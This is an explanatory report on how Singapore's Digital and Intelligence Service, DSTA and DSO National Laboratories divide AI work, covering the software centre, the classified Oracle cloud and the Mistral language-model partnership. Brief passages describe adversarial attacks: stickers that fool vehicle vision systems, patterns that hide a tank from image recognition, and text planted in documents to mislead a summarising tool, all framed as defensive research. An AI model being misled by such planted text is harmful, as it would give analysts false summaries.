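# How Singapore's Digital and Intelligence Service Works with DSTA and DSO National Laboratories on AI

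## The three organisations and who does what

The Digital and Intelligence Service (DIS) is the youngest of the four services of the Singapore Armed Forces (SAF), alongside the Army, Navy and Air Force. It gathers military intelligence, runs and defends the SAF's networks, and leads the force's adoption of digital tools, including artificial intelligence (AI). It depends on two older bodies outside the military chain of command for much of its technology. The Defence Science and Technology Agency (DSTA) engineers and buys systems for the Ministry of Defence (MINDEF) and the SAF. DSO National Laboratories (DSO) does defence research. MINDEF calls these two bodies and several of its own offices the Defence Technology Community.

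### A new service made from existing units

Singapore built DIS from existing defence organisations. The SAF had organised its specialists in command, control, communications, computers and intelligence (C4I) as a single community in 2012, and in 2017 MINDEF added a Defence Cyber Organisation to coordinate cybersecurity across the defence sector. Ng Eng Hen, the defence minister at the time, announced in March 2022 that these would become a service. In *Speech by Minister for Defence, Dr Ng Eng Hen* (2022), he said that the C4I community and its forerunners had supported the other three services for over 20 years, but that digital threats now called for a force with direct responsibility of its own. He also said that service status would help with recruitment and careers. AI was a smaller part of the case for DIS. MINDEF's *Fact Sheet* (2022), issued with the announcement, named it with cloud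 computing and data science as technologies that would get dedicated attention from the new service.

The change needed legislation. The *Singapore Armed Forces and Other Matters Act 2022* (Parliament of Singapore, 2022) added DIS to the SAF's founding statute and its head, the Chief of Digital and Intelligence Service, to the legal definition of a "Service Chief". Ng (2022) explained in *Speech by Minister for Defence Dr Ng Eng Hen at Second Reading* that the chief therefore sits on the Armed Forces Council and that the President appoints the chief at her own discretion, as with the heads of the Army, Navy and Air Force. In law, DIS is part of the armed forces, under the Chief of Defence Force, whereas DSTA and DSO are separate organisations.

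The inauguration parade took place on 28 October 2022. MINDEF's *Establishment of the Digital and Intelligence Service* names the first chief as Brigadier-General Lee Yi-Jin, a former artillery battalion commander who had led the C4I community and designed much of the new structure. He is now a major-general and also serves as Director Military Intelligence.

The ministry has been vague about the size of DIS. In March 2022 Ng compared the existing digital force to a battalion, which has some hundreds of soldiers, and said the SAF needed "a few brigades, perhaps even a Division-size force". His comparison did not include the intelligence staff, who make up much of DIS. In June, Yong (2022) reported in the *Straits Times* that details of the service's size would come later.

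MINDEF's *Fact Sheet* (2022) for the inauguration lists four commands under the service headquarters. One produces intelligence, another operates and protects the SAF's networks, a third handles electronic protection and psychological defence, and the fourth, a training command, was to follow in 2023. The Digital Ops-Tech Centre (DOTC), which employs the service's own software engineers, sits alongside the commands.

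Three staff departments completed the structure, and they have an unusual position. Each reports both to the Chief of DIS and to the Chief of Defence Force, so from inside one service they do staff work for the whole SAF:

- The Joint Intelligence Directorate supports decisions and operations with research and analysis, and looks after intelligence doctrine and standards.
- The Cyber Staff coordinated cybersecurity policy across the defence sector.
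- The Joint Digital and C4 Department writes the SAF's digital strategy and master plan, governs the resources that go with them, measures the force's digital progress and raises digital literacy.

The Joint Digital and C4 Department matters most for AI because it also works with the Defence Technology Community on technical standards and governance for SAF digital products. The stated aims include security and interoperability (the ability of systems from different builders to exchange data). Because the standards cover SAF products in general, DIS has a say in software that DSTA will build for the Army or Navy.

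A reorganisation in 2025 changed part of this structure. According to MINDEF's *Fact Sheet* (2025), it moved the Cyber Staff into a new Defence Cyber Command and turned the networks command into the SAF C4 and Digitalisation Command. The latter took in the DOTC and the SAF AI Centre, a unit set up in 2024 to speed up the use of AI.

### DSTA and DSO

DSTA is a statutory board, a public body set up by an Act of Parliament, with its own board and staff, and overseen by a ministry. It was formed on 15 March 2000, when, according to DSTA's *Two Awesome Decades of Defence Technology and Engineering*, eight entities inside MINDEF merged. The *Defence Science and Technology Agency Act 2000* (2000), on Singapore Statutes Online, lists them, including the ministry's procurement division, its directorate of research and development, and two computer organisations, one of which handled command and control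 systems. MINDEF thus moved much of its computing expertise to an agency 22 years before the SAF gained a digital service.

DSTA has broad legal functions. Legal Wires' *Defence Science and Technology Agency Act 2000*, a commentary that quotes the statute, lists advice to the ministry, technical services, acquisition, research and contract management. DSTA may also design and develop defence systems, alone or with partners, and the minister can give it directions. Its board keeps it close to its customers. The Singapore Government Directory's *Defence Science and Technology Agency* page lists the Chief of Defence Force and three senior MINDEF officials as members, along with outsiders such as a banker, a computing dean and the chairman of the defence manufacturer ST Engineering. None of the four service chiefs has a seat, so the Chief of Defence Force represents the interests of DIS on the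 board.

DSO is older and began in secret. Goh Keng Swee, then defence minister, started it in 1972 with three new engineering graduates, who worked on electronic warfare. It was called the Electronics Testing Centre (ETC), but Lee (2022) recalled in *PM Lee Hsien Loong at the DSO50 Jubilee Dinner* that the initials stood for the three engineers, Er, Toh and Chan. Lee, then prime minister, gave three reasons for having such a laboratory: others could buy whatever Singapore could, some technologies were not for sale to it at any price, and a purchase could reveal to an adversary what the SAF had.

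DSO left the ministry and became a corporation in April 1997. Lee (1997), then deputy prime minister, said in *Speech by DPM Lee Hsien Loong at the 25th Anniversary Dinner* that a research organisation needed autonomy over staff, money and management, and that red tape was especially burdensome to it. DSO's main mission was still to support the SAF. DSO is separate from government more in form than in control. Neo Kian Hong chaired both DSO and DSTA while he was Permanent Secretary for Defence Development, the official in charge of MINDEF's research and acquisitions (SMRT's *More about Mr Neo Kian Hong*).

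DSO publishes its size more readily than DIS does. Tham (2022), in *DSO remains indispensable to SAF, crucial to fourth Service*, put it at over 2,000 employees, and DSO National Laboratories says its staff include more than 1,700 research scientists and engineers. DSTA's public figure is only a range, 1,001 to 5,000 employees, on its LinkedIn profile. According to MINDEF's *Defence Science and Technology* page, the SAF and the Defence Technology Community together have 5,000 scientists and engineers. If the figures are of similar date, subtracting DSO's 1,700 leaves about 3,300 for DSTA, the SAF's own engineers, the ministry's technology offices and the Centre for Strategic Infocomm Technologies. The Centre is a smaller MINDEF agency that works on cyber defence and counter-terrorism, so its work partly overlaps with DIS's.

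### The division of roles

| Task | Who mainly does it | Where DIS comes in |
|---|---|---|
| State the need | The four services | States its own needs; steers the digital plans of the whole SAF |
| Set research priorities | Future Systems and Technology Directorate (MINDEF) | Is one of the four services whose requirements the directorate manages |
| Research | DSO | Is one user of the results |
| Engineer and buy | DSTA | Writes some software itself, through the DOTC |
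| Operate | The four services | Runs the SAF's strategic networks as well as its own tools |

The Future Systems and Technology Directorate, the least visible body in the table, writes the long-term research plans for MINDEF and the SAF, funds research and development, and runs experiments with the services to test new concepts, according to MINDEF's *Organisation* page. Its head, the Future Systems and Technology Architect, is also the ministry's Deputy Secretary for Technology. *Ng Chad Son*, a profile of a former Architect by DSTA's investment arm, Cap Vista, calls him the custodian of the ministry's research and experimentation portfolio. DIS therefore cannot simply order whatever research it likes from DSO, because a large request has to fit within a portfolio that the directorate manages for all four services.

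Senior people move between these bodies, which probably helps coordination as much as the formal structure does. Ng Chad-Son became Deputy Secretary for Technology in 2022 and chief executive of DSTA in May 2024. Roy Chan succeeded him on 1 September 2026, as MINDEF had announced in *Change in Chief Executive of Defence Science and Technology Agency* (2026), and the government directory now lists Ng as Permanent Secretary for Defence Development. DSTA's chairman, Melvyn Ong, was Chief of Defence Force when DIS held its first parade.

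A parliamentary reply of August 2026 confirms the outline and adds a lower layer, the services' own "innovation entities". Asked how many innovation laboratories the SAF's various arms had, Chan (2026), in *Written Reply by Minister for Defence Chan Chun Sing to Parliamentary Question*, gave no number. He said that the directorate manages research and technology requirements at ministry level, that all four services have innovation entities which experiment and build prototypes, and that DSTA and DSO turn ideas into capabilities. His examples were an Air Force application that cut engineers' qualification time from six months to four, and a trial of drone swarms that mapped terrain in three dimensions. He named no DIS project, so the reply is good evidence that DIS has such an entity but does not show what it has made.

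### One user among four, and a builder too

DSTA and DSO serve the whole of the SAF. MINDEF credited DSTA under Ng Chad-Son with projects including submarines, infantry fighting vehicles, F-35 fighters and a training area in Australia, as well as AI. DSO works on satellites, guided weapons and chemical defence. An AI system that either body announces "for the SAF" may therefore be used by DIS, but it may equally be used by a frigate crew or an artillery unit. However, Tham quotes Ng Eng Hen as saying that DSO enabled the other services and "DIS more so", because DIS's work centres on cyber, intelligence and information. Ng was making a forecast in July 2022, three months before DIS was inaugurated.

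DIS also develops software and AI itself. *SAF sets up new Digital and Intelligence Service* (Teo, 2022) quotes Colonel Letchumanan Narayanan, who headed the office that set up DIS, describing the DOTC as "a digital software start-up within the SAF". The service recruits uniformed C4 Experts, who write software and work on data science and AI, and civilians with similar skills. It also trains conscripts as Digital Specialists, who serve for four years, develop AI models and earn half the credits for a university degree. According to the Digital and Intelligence Service's *Our Commands* page, the DOTC is still responsible for developing a software workforce that delivers digital tools.

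In-house engineers make DIS a better-informed customer of the technical bodies, even when they build nothing. Lee likewise presented the creation of DIS as a stage in a long process by which SAF officers learned to define requirements and understand design trade-offs, and so became full partners of DSO. DSTA's then chief executive told the defence publisher Janes that the agency also places engineers inside SAF units, at home and on exercises abroad, so that they can build and adjust prototypes beside the users (Nishanth P, in *Special Report*).

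### A hypothetical request

To see how the three organisations would work together, suppose analysts in the Joint Intelligence Command receive more reports than they can read and want a tool that summarises each one in a paragraph.

They would first specify which reports they need summarised, in which languages, at what level of secrecy, and which mistakes they could tolerate. Clumsy wording would do little harm, but a summary that left out the one line about a planned attack would be worse than no summary. The Joint Intelligence Directorate, which is responsible for intelligence standards, could specify what every summary must contain.

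The next decision would be whether the task needed research. If a commercial product could do the job safely, DSTA could buy and adapt it. If not, the Future Systems and Technology Directorate would have to judge whether the problem deserved research money. In 1997, Lee set out three tests for DSO's projects that would still apply: a large operational payoff, a task within DSO's abilities, and a good reason to do it in-house, either because it had to be secret or because no supplier would sell the solution.

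DSO's researchers might then measure how often a language model leaves out or invents facts, and try to reduce both. They might also study how an adversary could mislead a summarising tool by planting text in a document. DSO has worked on a similar weakness in image recognition. In 2022 it showed models that it had hardened against patterns an enemy could add to an object, for instance to hide a tank. The analysts would want something usable soon, while the researchers would want time. Lee described this tension between a laboratory and its military customer as permanent: "Fundamental insights do not occur on demand."

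DSTA would turn the result into a working system. Its engineers would buy the hardware and licences, connect the tool to the report archive, restrict access by clearance and test the tool with the analysts. They would follow standards that the Joint Digital and C4 Department had helped to write. The SAF C4 and Digitalisation Command could then run the tool on the military's networks, and the analysts would use it and report faults.

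DIS's own engineers in the DOTC could also take a much shorter route, building a first version from an existing model and handing it directly to the analysts. DSTA could join later if the tool had to serve the whole SAF, and DSO might never be involved. DSTA could also do the research itself, as it has AI engineers who work on language. The finished tool might look the same in every case, so an observer could not tell from the tool alone who made it.

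### "Six arms"

The defence minister gives the technical bodies a rank close to that of the services. In the budget debate of 27 February 2026, Chan (2026), in *Speech by Minister for Defence, Mr Chan Chun Sing*, told Parliament that Singapore's defence capability must have six arms: the Army, Air Force, Navy, DIS, defence technology community and defence industries. He said that years of investment in DSO and DSTA had built up scientists and engineers "with expertise that money cannot buy". Local industry enables Singapore to produce at scale and to develop classified systems that it could not purchase.

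Chan introduced the six arms with the words "in my mind", and his description does not change any organisation's legal status. The SAF still has four services, DSTA is still a statutory board and DSO is still a corporation. In the same speech, Chan said one of his rules for defence spending was to buy the most cost-effective system whatever its source, and to develop a Singaporean one where resilience or unusual needs required it. He added that the SAF does not disclose every capability it develops and chooses when to announce its acquisitions.

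## 2022 to 2024: in-house engineers, a classified cloud and new research labs

DIS began planning its own software team before it formally existed. In June 2022, four months before the inauguration parade, MINDEF's *Updates to the Establishment of the Digital and Intelligence Service* (2022) gave the DOTC two purposes: to be a "quick response force" for new operational needs in the digital domain, and to build up a core of people skilled in data science and AI. The ministry also wanted it to be the SAF's centre of expertise in digital technology, working with the Defence Technology Community, other government agencies, universities and companies.

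Under the staffing plan, digital experts would rotate among the DOTC, the SAF's operational units and the outside partners. By working beside intelligence analysts, engineers would learn which of the analysts' problems software could solve. They would also bring back methods from their time at companies. Units could bring their own projects to the DOTC, which would provide tools, a working environment and mentors. DIS opened its new digital careers to both graduates and mid-career recruits, and offered some of them short-term employment.

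Setting up the centre took about two years. In February 2023, MINDEF's *Update on the Digital and Intelligence Service (DIS)' Capability Development Efforts* (2023) stated that it would be operational in 2024. Colonel David Kok, the head of the DOTC, says in MINDEF's *The Digital Ops-Tech Centre Enhances In-House Software Engineering for the SAF* (2024) that a small team started in late 2022, spent its first year on training, recruitment and working practices, and became an operational centre in 2024.

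### What the DOTC had built by October 2024

Heng Chee How, then Senior Minister of State for Defence, visited the DOTC on 30 October 2024 and watched demonstrations of its products. The main one was Pinpoint, a cloud platform on which soldiers and public officers store, search and share photographs and videos. Its product manager told MINDEF that more than 300 units and agencies had joined since its launch in late March. That is quick growth for seven months, although the figure doesn't show how many people use Pinpoint regularly.

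The DOTC was about to add two AI functions to Pinpoint. The first, semantic search, finds images by meaning. A model turns the images and the user's query into lists of numbers, and the search returns the images whose numbers are closest to the query's. A user could search for "soldiers crossing a river" and find a photograph that nobody had labelled that way. The second, reverse image search, starts from a picture and looks for matches. The ministry expected it to help agencies combat misinformation. It could show, for example, that a photograph circulating as new evidence of an incident was several years old.

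At an Army innovation event the same year, DOTC (2024) also showed Trackr, which records activities and calculates readiness figures from them, and Pressify, which produces documents and presentations. It already called Pinpoint "AI-assisted" but did not explain which functions used AI. Pressify has since changed a good deal, and DOTC now presents it as an AI platform that filters, summarises and translates information. In 2024 most of what the centre showed in public was useful office software. The AI core in the 2022 plan was less visible, though a military software team may well have had other products it could not show.

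The visitors also met the first group of reservists whom DIS had reassigned to the DOTC because they were software engineers in civilian life. The reservists were taking part in a hackathon where developers and users from across the SAF built prototypes together. Heng said such reservists could enlarge the development teams or supply rare skills in an emergency, and that they needed to work with the regular staff in peacetime to be ready.

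### An in-house team or a DSTA programme

An in-house team is most useful for jobs that are too small or too changeable for a large procurement. A unit that wants a better way to find its photographs would struggle to justify a formal programme, but DOTC can build a rough version, watch people use it and fix what annoys them. DOTC says its entirely in-house development staff, knowledge of the SAF and rapid prototyping set it apart. Its engineers can also travel to users, as some did for Exercise Wallaby in Australia in 2025.

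DSTA's advantage is in large systems that need hardware, networks and contractors as well as software, such as the Army's new command system. MINDEF's *Defence Technology Prize 2022 Award Winners* (2022) describes how DSTA led the design and managed the development, while the Army supplied the requirements. ST Engineering and NCS helped build the cloud and network infrastructure. The team needed expertise in land combat, cybersecurity and buildings. It delivered a cloud on the SAF's own premises, smaller "cloudlets" for the battlefield, and several layers of cyber defence. A software team like the DOTC could write an application for such a system but would struggle to equip the entire Army.

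Speed is not a very reliable way to distinguish the DOTC from DSTA, because DSTA's team also worked in short development cycles and released early versions to users. A programme like this is slow mostly because so many things have to work together, and the DOTC would face the same delays if it took on the same job.

DSTA probably also has the advantage in maintenance. Rotation spreads knowledge around the SAF but takes people away from the software they wrote. Digital Specialists serve for four years, and reservists come back for only part of each year. A product that hundreds of units depend on will still need repairs after the people who wrote it have left. Under the 2023 plan, the DOTC would build products for the whole SAF with the Defence Technology Community, so the ministry did not intend the DOTC to replace DSTA.

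### From sensor data to a commander's options

The joint Command and Control Information System (CCIS) is a better-documented case of the SAF and DSTA building something together. The SAF used a CCIS in the command post at Exercise Forging Sabre in 2021. According to MINDEF's *SAF Harnesses Artificial Intelligence and Data Analytics* (2021), its purpose was to shorten the time between detecting a target and striking it, and to improve the decisions in between. In a reply to the publisher Janes, written jointly with DSTA, MINDEF (2024) described the joint system as part of the SAF's plan for a "smart command post". In outline, it works like this:

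1. Drones and other sensors send in video, along with telemetry, which is data such as a drone's position.
2. Software picks out objects of interest in the video and classifies them. Rahmat (2023) reported for Janes that an upgraded version, on trial in Idaho in September 2023, could do this in real time with the feed from a Heron 1 drone.
3. The joint system exchanges video, telemetry and target information with the Army's own command system, so that both headquarters can work from the same data.
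4. Algorithms match the available weapons to the targets and produce options, from which the commanders choose.

The reply does not describe the matching algorithm, but the textbook version of the problem shows why a computer helps. Suppose weapon A has a 90% chance of destroying target 1 and an 80% chance of destroying target 2, while weapon B has chances of 70% and 10%. If A takes target 1 and B takes target 2, the expected number of targets destroyed is 0.9 + 0.1 = 1.0. If they swap targets, it rises to 0.8 + 0.7 = 1.5, even though A is then not used on the target it is most likely to destroy. Two weapons and two targets are easy to work out by hand, but ten of each can be paired in more than 3.6 million ways. A real system must also consider range, timing, ammunition and the risk to civilians, and it depends on correct classification in step 2. If the software mistakes a lorry for a missile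 launcher, the algorithm will choose a weapon to use against the lorry.

MINDEF credits the joint CCIS to "the SAF and DSTA" and does not mention DIS in connection with it. DIS runs the SAF's strategic networks, so it probably helps carry the data, but the reply is not evidence that DIS designed the system or wrote its AI.

### The classified cloud pilot

According to MINDEF, DIS has worked with DSTA since 2022 on a pilot of a dedicated cloud for classified information and the programs that process it. A dedicated cloud is a pool of computers shared by the users and programs of a single customer. By October 2024, DIS and DSTA were talking to large commercial providers about systems that would run on the ministry's own premises. This would let the SAF use a provider's current technology without sending secrets to the provider's data centres. A contract with the American company Oracle followed.

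The reply gives no figures for the pilot's size and mentions no AI system running on it. The pilot matters for AI because it could supply three things that a military AI project needs and a single unit would find hard to provide.

An AI project first needs data, such as intelligence reports for a tool that summarises them or pictures of vehicles for a model that recognises them. If each unit keeps its files on a separate system, engineers have to negotiate access and convert formats before they can test an idea. Classified files make this harder because staff cannot upload them to a public AI service.

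It also needs computing power. Training a large model takes many specialised processors for days or weeks, and running one for thousands of users takes a steady supply of computing power. A shared cloud lets projects share expensive hardware that would otherwise sit idle between jobs.

Finally, the tool has to reach its users, and DSTA's work for the Army shows how much a common platform can help. The Army used to equip its formations in stages, so it had several generations of command system in use at once. The cloud allowed it to replace them with a single system, so an improvement could go to every formation without separate versions for old and new equipment. However, in October 2024 MINDEF still spoke of "plans" to use the cloud's full capability in warfighting systems, so this work was far from finished.

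### Research outside the defence laboratories

While DIS and DSTA worked on platforms, the ministry was looking beyond its own laboratories for AI research. Heng (2023) said in *Speech by Senior Minister of State for Defence, Mr Heng Chee How* that Singapore had traditionally done much of its defence research in-house, but that no single organisation had a monopoly on AI. Volunteers and academics were improving open models, and some now rivalled commercial ones. The ministry would therefore collaborate widely, with the Defence Technology Community in a key role. This departed from the reasoning behind DSO, which Singapore had founded to develop what it could not buy.

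The French-Singaporean AI laboratory came out of this policy. The two defence ministries signed the agreement on 19 April 2023, and MINDEF's *Singapore and France Defence Ministries to Establish First Joint R&D Lab* (2023) describes it as MINDEF's first joint laboratory in Singapore with a foreign partner. The Future Systems and Technology Directorate and the French Defence Innovation Agency steer it. The French National Centre for Scientific Research (CNRS) and Temasek Laboratories, a research institute at the National University of Singapore, lead the work. The proposed topics were:

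- computer vision that watches image and video feeds for threats;
- analysis of geographical data;
- visual recognition that keeps working in difficult conditions or under attack; and
- language processing that extracts and summarises information for reports.

The French Ministry of the Armed Forces' *France and Singapore Defence Ministries to Establish First Joint R&D Lab* (2023) adds that French and Singaporean researchers would carry out every project as a joint team, producing studies and, where necessary, models or demonstrators. It lists intelligence, command and control, and decision support among the areas of application, all of which matter to DIS.

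Yet neither announcement mentions DIS, DSTA or DSO. This suggests that the directorate and the universities can start early research well before a military user or an engineering agency is formally involved. DSO's absence is more surprising, since it is the national defence laboratory. Perhaps the ministries preferred academic partners for work they would share with another country. DSO may also have contributed without being mentioned, because the lead institutions were free to bring in others.

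In May 2025 the ministries signed a letter of intent to enhance the laboratory and to involve operational users and industry, according to MINDEF's *Defence Deliverables Signed During President Emmanuel Macron's State Visit to Singapore* (2025). By then they had identified uses in analysis, countering disinformation, autonomous systems and testing AI systems. MINDEF did not say which service the operational users would come from.

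### The AI Grand Challenge

In December 2022, the directorate and DSO launched the AI Grand Challenge, a pair of research competitions, with AI Singapore, the national AI programme. The three organisations wrote the problem statements together. AI Singapore's *S$20M research funding to address challenges* (2023) reports that 16 teams submitted proposals and that five won funding on 26 July 2023. Each would get up to S$4 million over three years.

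The "Robust AI" challenge dealt with attacks on the vision systems of self-driving vehicles. An attacker might make a car mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign by adding a few stickers that a person would hardly notice. The teams had to design systems that recover at least 80% of their original accuracy after such physical attacks. A system that is normally right 95% of the time would have to be right at least 76% of the time under attack. This is a demanding research target, but a car that misread almost a quarter of the altered signs would still be dangerous.

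Three teams won funding for this problem. Rui Tan's team at Nanyang Technological University (NTU) proposed to keep changing the AI models in the vehicle, so that an attacker who found a weakness in one could not exploit it for long. Shuzhi Sam Ge's team at the National University of Singapore planned a neural network that adjusts its own behaviour during an attack. Yang Liu's team, also at NTU, planned to generate realistic road scenes containing many kinds of attack and to develop defences that combine several views and sensors. The research has clear military relevance, since DSO itself works on protecting image recognition from such attacks.

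"AI for Materials Discovery" called for materials that are 50% lighter and perform at least as well. The method is inverse design, which starts with the properties an engineer wants and searches for a material that has them. Bo An's team at NTU proposed a general platform with a database, a model that predicts properties and another that suggests new materials. Ivor Tsang's team at A*STAR, a government research agency, proposed using generative AI to design light alloys and composites, with scientific knowledge built in to make up for scarce data. Heng gave a drone chassis as a possible use.

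The first stage was due to run until about mid-2026. Near its end, the organisers would decide which teams could receive up to S$5 million more over two years to work with government agencies to adapt their techniques for civilian and military use. DIS had no announced role. In March 2025, Ng told Parliament only that over time the SAF could "harvest good ideas for its needs".

### DIS makes its own agreement with AI Singapore

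DIS went directly to AI Singapore for skills. The two signed a memorandum of understanding on 13 May 2023, less than seven months after the service's inauguration. According to MINDEF's *AI Singapore and the Digital and Intelligence Service Sign Memorandum of Understanding* (2023), DIS staff would take AI Singapore's courses. AI Singapore's apprentices would work on DIS projects, and DIS could offer some of them jobs. The service would also use 100 Experiments, a scheme in which AI Singapore helps organisations apply AI to their own problems.

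The technical aims included large language models and reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding successful actions. DIS wanted to use such techniques in its own operations and those of the wider SAF. That July, Heng said DIS was already using analytics to hunt for cyber threats.

MINDEF said that DIS needed to keep up with academia and industry to "complement" the AI capabilities of the Defence Technology Community. DIS was therefore developing a way to gain AI expertise without going through DSTA or DSO, though it still expected to work with both. The agreement was a plan, however, and the announcement included no targets for the number of apprentices, projects or recruits.

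### Prizes for joint teams

The best evidence that DIS, DSTA and DSO had finished AI projects together is an engineering award from the 2023 Defence Technology Prize, which MINDEF gives to engineers and scientists. The award went to the Advanced Imagery Management Systems Team, which DSTA led with members from DSO and DIS. According to MINDEF's *Defence Technology Prize 2023 Award Winners* (2023), the team delivered a complete system that used computer vision and resource optimisation to manage large volumes of data. The team's leader worked in DSTA's air systems centre, so some of the images may have come from aircraft, but the citation does not identify their source.

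A year later DSO and DIS won a research award for language processing. MINDEF's *Defence Engineers and Scientists Honoured for Excellence and Innovation in Defence Technology* (2024) credits the DSO-led team with saving significant time and staff effort in analysing information. DSO had long experience in this field. Its researcher Chieu Hai Leong belonged to a prize-winning document analysis team in 2007 and won an individual prize in 2022 for building up DSO's language technology. DSO and DIS also won a 2024 award for information security, but its citation does not mention AI.

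These awards fit the division of roles fairly well, with DSTA leading the engineering team and DSO the research teams. DIS's contribution is less certain. In other winning teams, such as those for the Army's command system and the Navy's submarines, the service supplied the operational requirements. DIS may have done the same, or its own engineers may have written some of the software. The citations also give no measurements, so the size of the claimed labour savings is unclear.

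In 2025 DSTA and DSO won an engineering award for an analysis system that combines commercial products, in-house software, large language models and linguistics. DIS does not appear in the project, although the system is close to its work. MINDEF's *Defence Technology Prize 2025 Team (Research & Development) Award Winner* (2025) reports that the system is already in operational use and has helped the SAF, but does not identify which part of the SAF uses it.

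## 2024 to mid-2025: the SAF AI Centre, the Oracle cloud and the Mistral language models

By mid-2024, DIS had its own software engineers in the DOTC and an agreement with AI Singapore to train its staff. In August it added a unit for AI, the SAF AI Centre. Within a few days in March 2025, DIS put the centre under a new command, DSTA announced a contract with Oracle for a cloud that can run AI beside secret data, and MINDEF, DSTA and DSO announced that they would develop language models with the French company Mistral AI.

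### The SAF AI Centre

MINDEF gave the centre three tasks: to encourage innovation in AI, to speed up its adoption and to build up the SAF's own expertise. In practice, according to the Digital and Intelligence Service's job advertisement *Senior AI Developer*, a senior developer leads a team of junior ones, agrees with the services what a project should achieve, oversees data preparation and monitors products once they are in use. Monitoring is needed because a model can get worse without any change to its code. For example, a model that recognises vehicles in drone footage may become less accurate if an adversary repaints the vehicles or the SAF buys a different camera.

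AI Singapore has advertised for an experienced engineer to mentor the centre's teams, help them choose real projects to learn from and prepare them for professional certification. This seems to have resulted from the 2023 agreement with AI Singapore. The centre's head, Shawn Kan, said safe, reliable and robust AI was among its main concerns, according to GovInsider's *Singapore's defence sector sees more coordinated efforts in AI and cybersecurity*.

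Official accounts differ on when the centre began. MINDEF's fact sheet of 3 March 2025 gives 2024, but two weeks later Ng (2025), in *Speech by Minister for Defence Dr Ng Eng Hen at the Inauguration*, said that the new command would "establish" it. The 2024 date is almost certainly right. The job advertisement gives August 2024, and Yong (2025), in *DIS SETS UP TWO COMMANDS TO COUNTER CYBER THREATS*, reported that the chief of staff of DIS told reporters the service had assembled its new commands from entities "pre-existing in DIS". Ng may have meant only that the centre was getting a formal place in the command.

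### One command for networks and software

Ng inaugurated the SAF C4 and Digitalisation Command on 18 March 2025, with Brigadier-General Wong Hong Kai as its commander. It has four parts:

- The C4 Operations Group runs the SAF's strategic networks.
- The Operations Support IT Group plans, develops and manages the information technology that supports MINDEF and SAF operations.
- The DOTC writes software.
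- The SAF AI Centre develops AI and helps the rest of the SAF to use it.

An AI tool usually needs several of these groups. If the centre trains a model that sorts maintenance reports, the DOTC might build the application around it, and the network engineers would have to find computing capacity and connect the users. Until 2025 the DOTC sat outside the command that ran the networks, so a dispute over priorities could go up to the service headquarters, whereas now a brigadier-general can settle it. Ng also said that about 500 reservists held posts in this command and the new Defence Cyber Command, some of them in AI and cloud engineering.

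Much of his speech was about threats, but he was also wary of technology providers. He said they had "huge commercial interests" and that the SAF should not be "enticed by hype or false hope", which would waste time and money. He wanted MINDEF and the SAF to be "smart and sophisticated buyers", and he gave DIS the job of guiding the SAF to the right tool for each task.

The AI Centre could help with this by testing products on the SAF's own data. Suppose a company advertises software that identifies vehicles correctly 95% of the time. If it achieved that on clear daytime photographs, the SAF would want to know how well the software does on a thousand frames from SAF drones, some taken through haze or tree cover.

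In the same speech, Ng also welcomed the Oracle contract and listed DIS's arrangements with Google, Microsoft and other companies. Roy Chan, then a deputy chief executive of DSTA, told GovInsider that adapting commercial products cost little compared with specialised defence systems. He gave the example of speech-to-text software, which lets soldiers enter information while keeping their hands on their rifles.

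### The Oracle contract

Oracle (2025) announced its contract with DSTA on the day of the inauguration. DSTA signed on behalf of MINDEF and the SAF for an Oracle Cloud Isolated Region, the company's air-gapped cloud. DIS may use it to develop and deploy AI for the SAF's missions. The contract continues work on a dedicated cloud that DSTA and DIS began in 2022.

Ng Chad-Son, then DSTA's chief executive, called the arrangement a "pilot collaboration". The announcement includes no price, capacity or opening date, and does not commit MINDEF to moving its command systems to Oracle.

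An ordinary cloud customer rents computers in a provider's data centre and reaches them over the internet. In an air-gapped cloud, the provider's equipment is on the customer's premises and connects only to the customer's own classified network. Oracle (2026) offers more than 200 services this way, including databases, processors for training AI and ready-made language models. Because these services match those in its public cloud, a developer can build and test an application there with non-sensitive data, then move it to the air-gapped cloud.

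New software cannot arrive over the internet, so Oracle prepares update packages and the customer's staff install them. A package can come in by a separate route, such as a physical disk, or through a cross-domain solution, a guarded gateway that controls what passes between networks with different levels of secrecy. Very little goes out, and only by processes the customer has approved.

AI models also come in as files. Once a model is inside, an analyst can ask it to compare two secret reports, and the reports, the question and the answer all stay on the classified network. Breaking Defense's *Oracle teams up with Singapore defense agency to pilot air-gapped cloud platform* adds that Oracle's system can handle US information classified up to "Secret", and that Oracle is one of four companies in the Pentagon's main cloud programme. Neither fact establishes what classification level MINDEF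 allows on its own system.

### What isolation costs

Staffing is the most obvious burden of an isolated region. Oracle estimates that each one needs about 50 customer or partner staff at first, trained to the same standards as Oracle's own, although it expects automation to reduce the number. DIS and DSTA also want engineers like these for other work. Construction takes about 12 months. If that held for Singapore, the cloud would have opened in spring 2026 at the earliest. Oracle also starts customers with two regions, so that one can take over if the other fails, and the customer has to house and power both.

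Capacity is also less flexible. A company that needs a thousand extra processors for a week can rent them from a public cloud. MINDEF can use only what it has installed, so it must either pay for machines that sometimes stand idle or make projects wait.

Security is a harder trade-off, because Oracle describes patching in an isolated region as "infrequent", so known flaws can remain open for some time. In his inauguration speech, Ng said that hackers took about two months on average to exploit a flaw in 2018 and 2019, but only five days by 2023, and that AI could shorten this to minutes. An attacker on the internet cannot reach an air-gapped system directly, so a late patch is less dangerous there than on a public website. But a disloyal employee or a tampered update package could bypass the air gap and exploit flaws that have not yet been patched.

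The customer also still depends on Oracle for hardware and updates. If Oracle stopped supplying them, the cloud could probably keep running for a while, but its hardware and software would become outdated. For a country worried about access to foreign technology, that is still much better than a service that a foreign supplier could shut off overnight.

### The agreement with Mistral

Mistral's connection with MINDEF began in 2024, when the ministry wrote to the company. Geoff Soon, Mistral's vice president of revenue for Asia-Pacific, said in *Mistral opens Asia-Pacific headquarters in Singapore, betting on 'sovereign AI'* (Ang, 2026) that Mistral had about 20 employees at the time and that the message went to spam. Someone then phoned to say that it was fairly important.

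MINDEF, DSTA and DSO announced the partnership at the Singapore Defence Technology Summit in March 2025. They would fine-tune Mistral's large language models and develop a mixture-of-experts model suited to Singapore, with support from AI Singapore. The announcement in Asia Pacific Defence Reporter gives mission planning as the main example of the models' use. A planner may need tide tables, maintenance records and lessons from an earlier exercise, all in different documents. A language model could help find the relevant passages and combine them into an answer. Gayle Chan, a deputy chief executive of DSTA, said that planning meant analysing vast amounts of data under severe time pressure.

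The partners called it critical that they could run the models on their own premises, in networks separate from the internet. Mistral releases the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) for many of its models, so customers can copy them to their own machines. Running a model privately also protects the questions users ask, which can be sensitive themselves. If planners asked a public service about the currents in a particular strait every day for a week, the provider could tell from its records where the SAF was thinking of operating.

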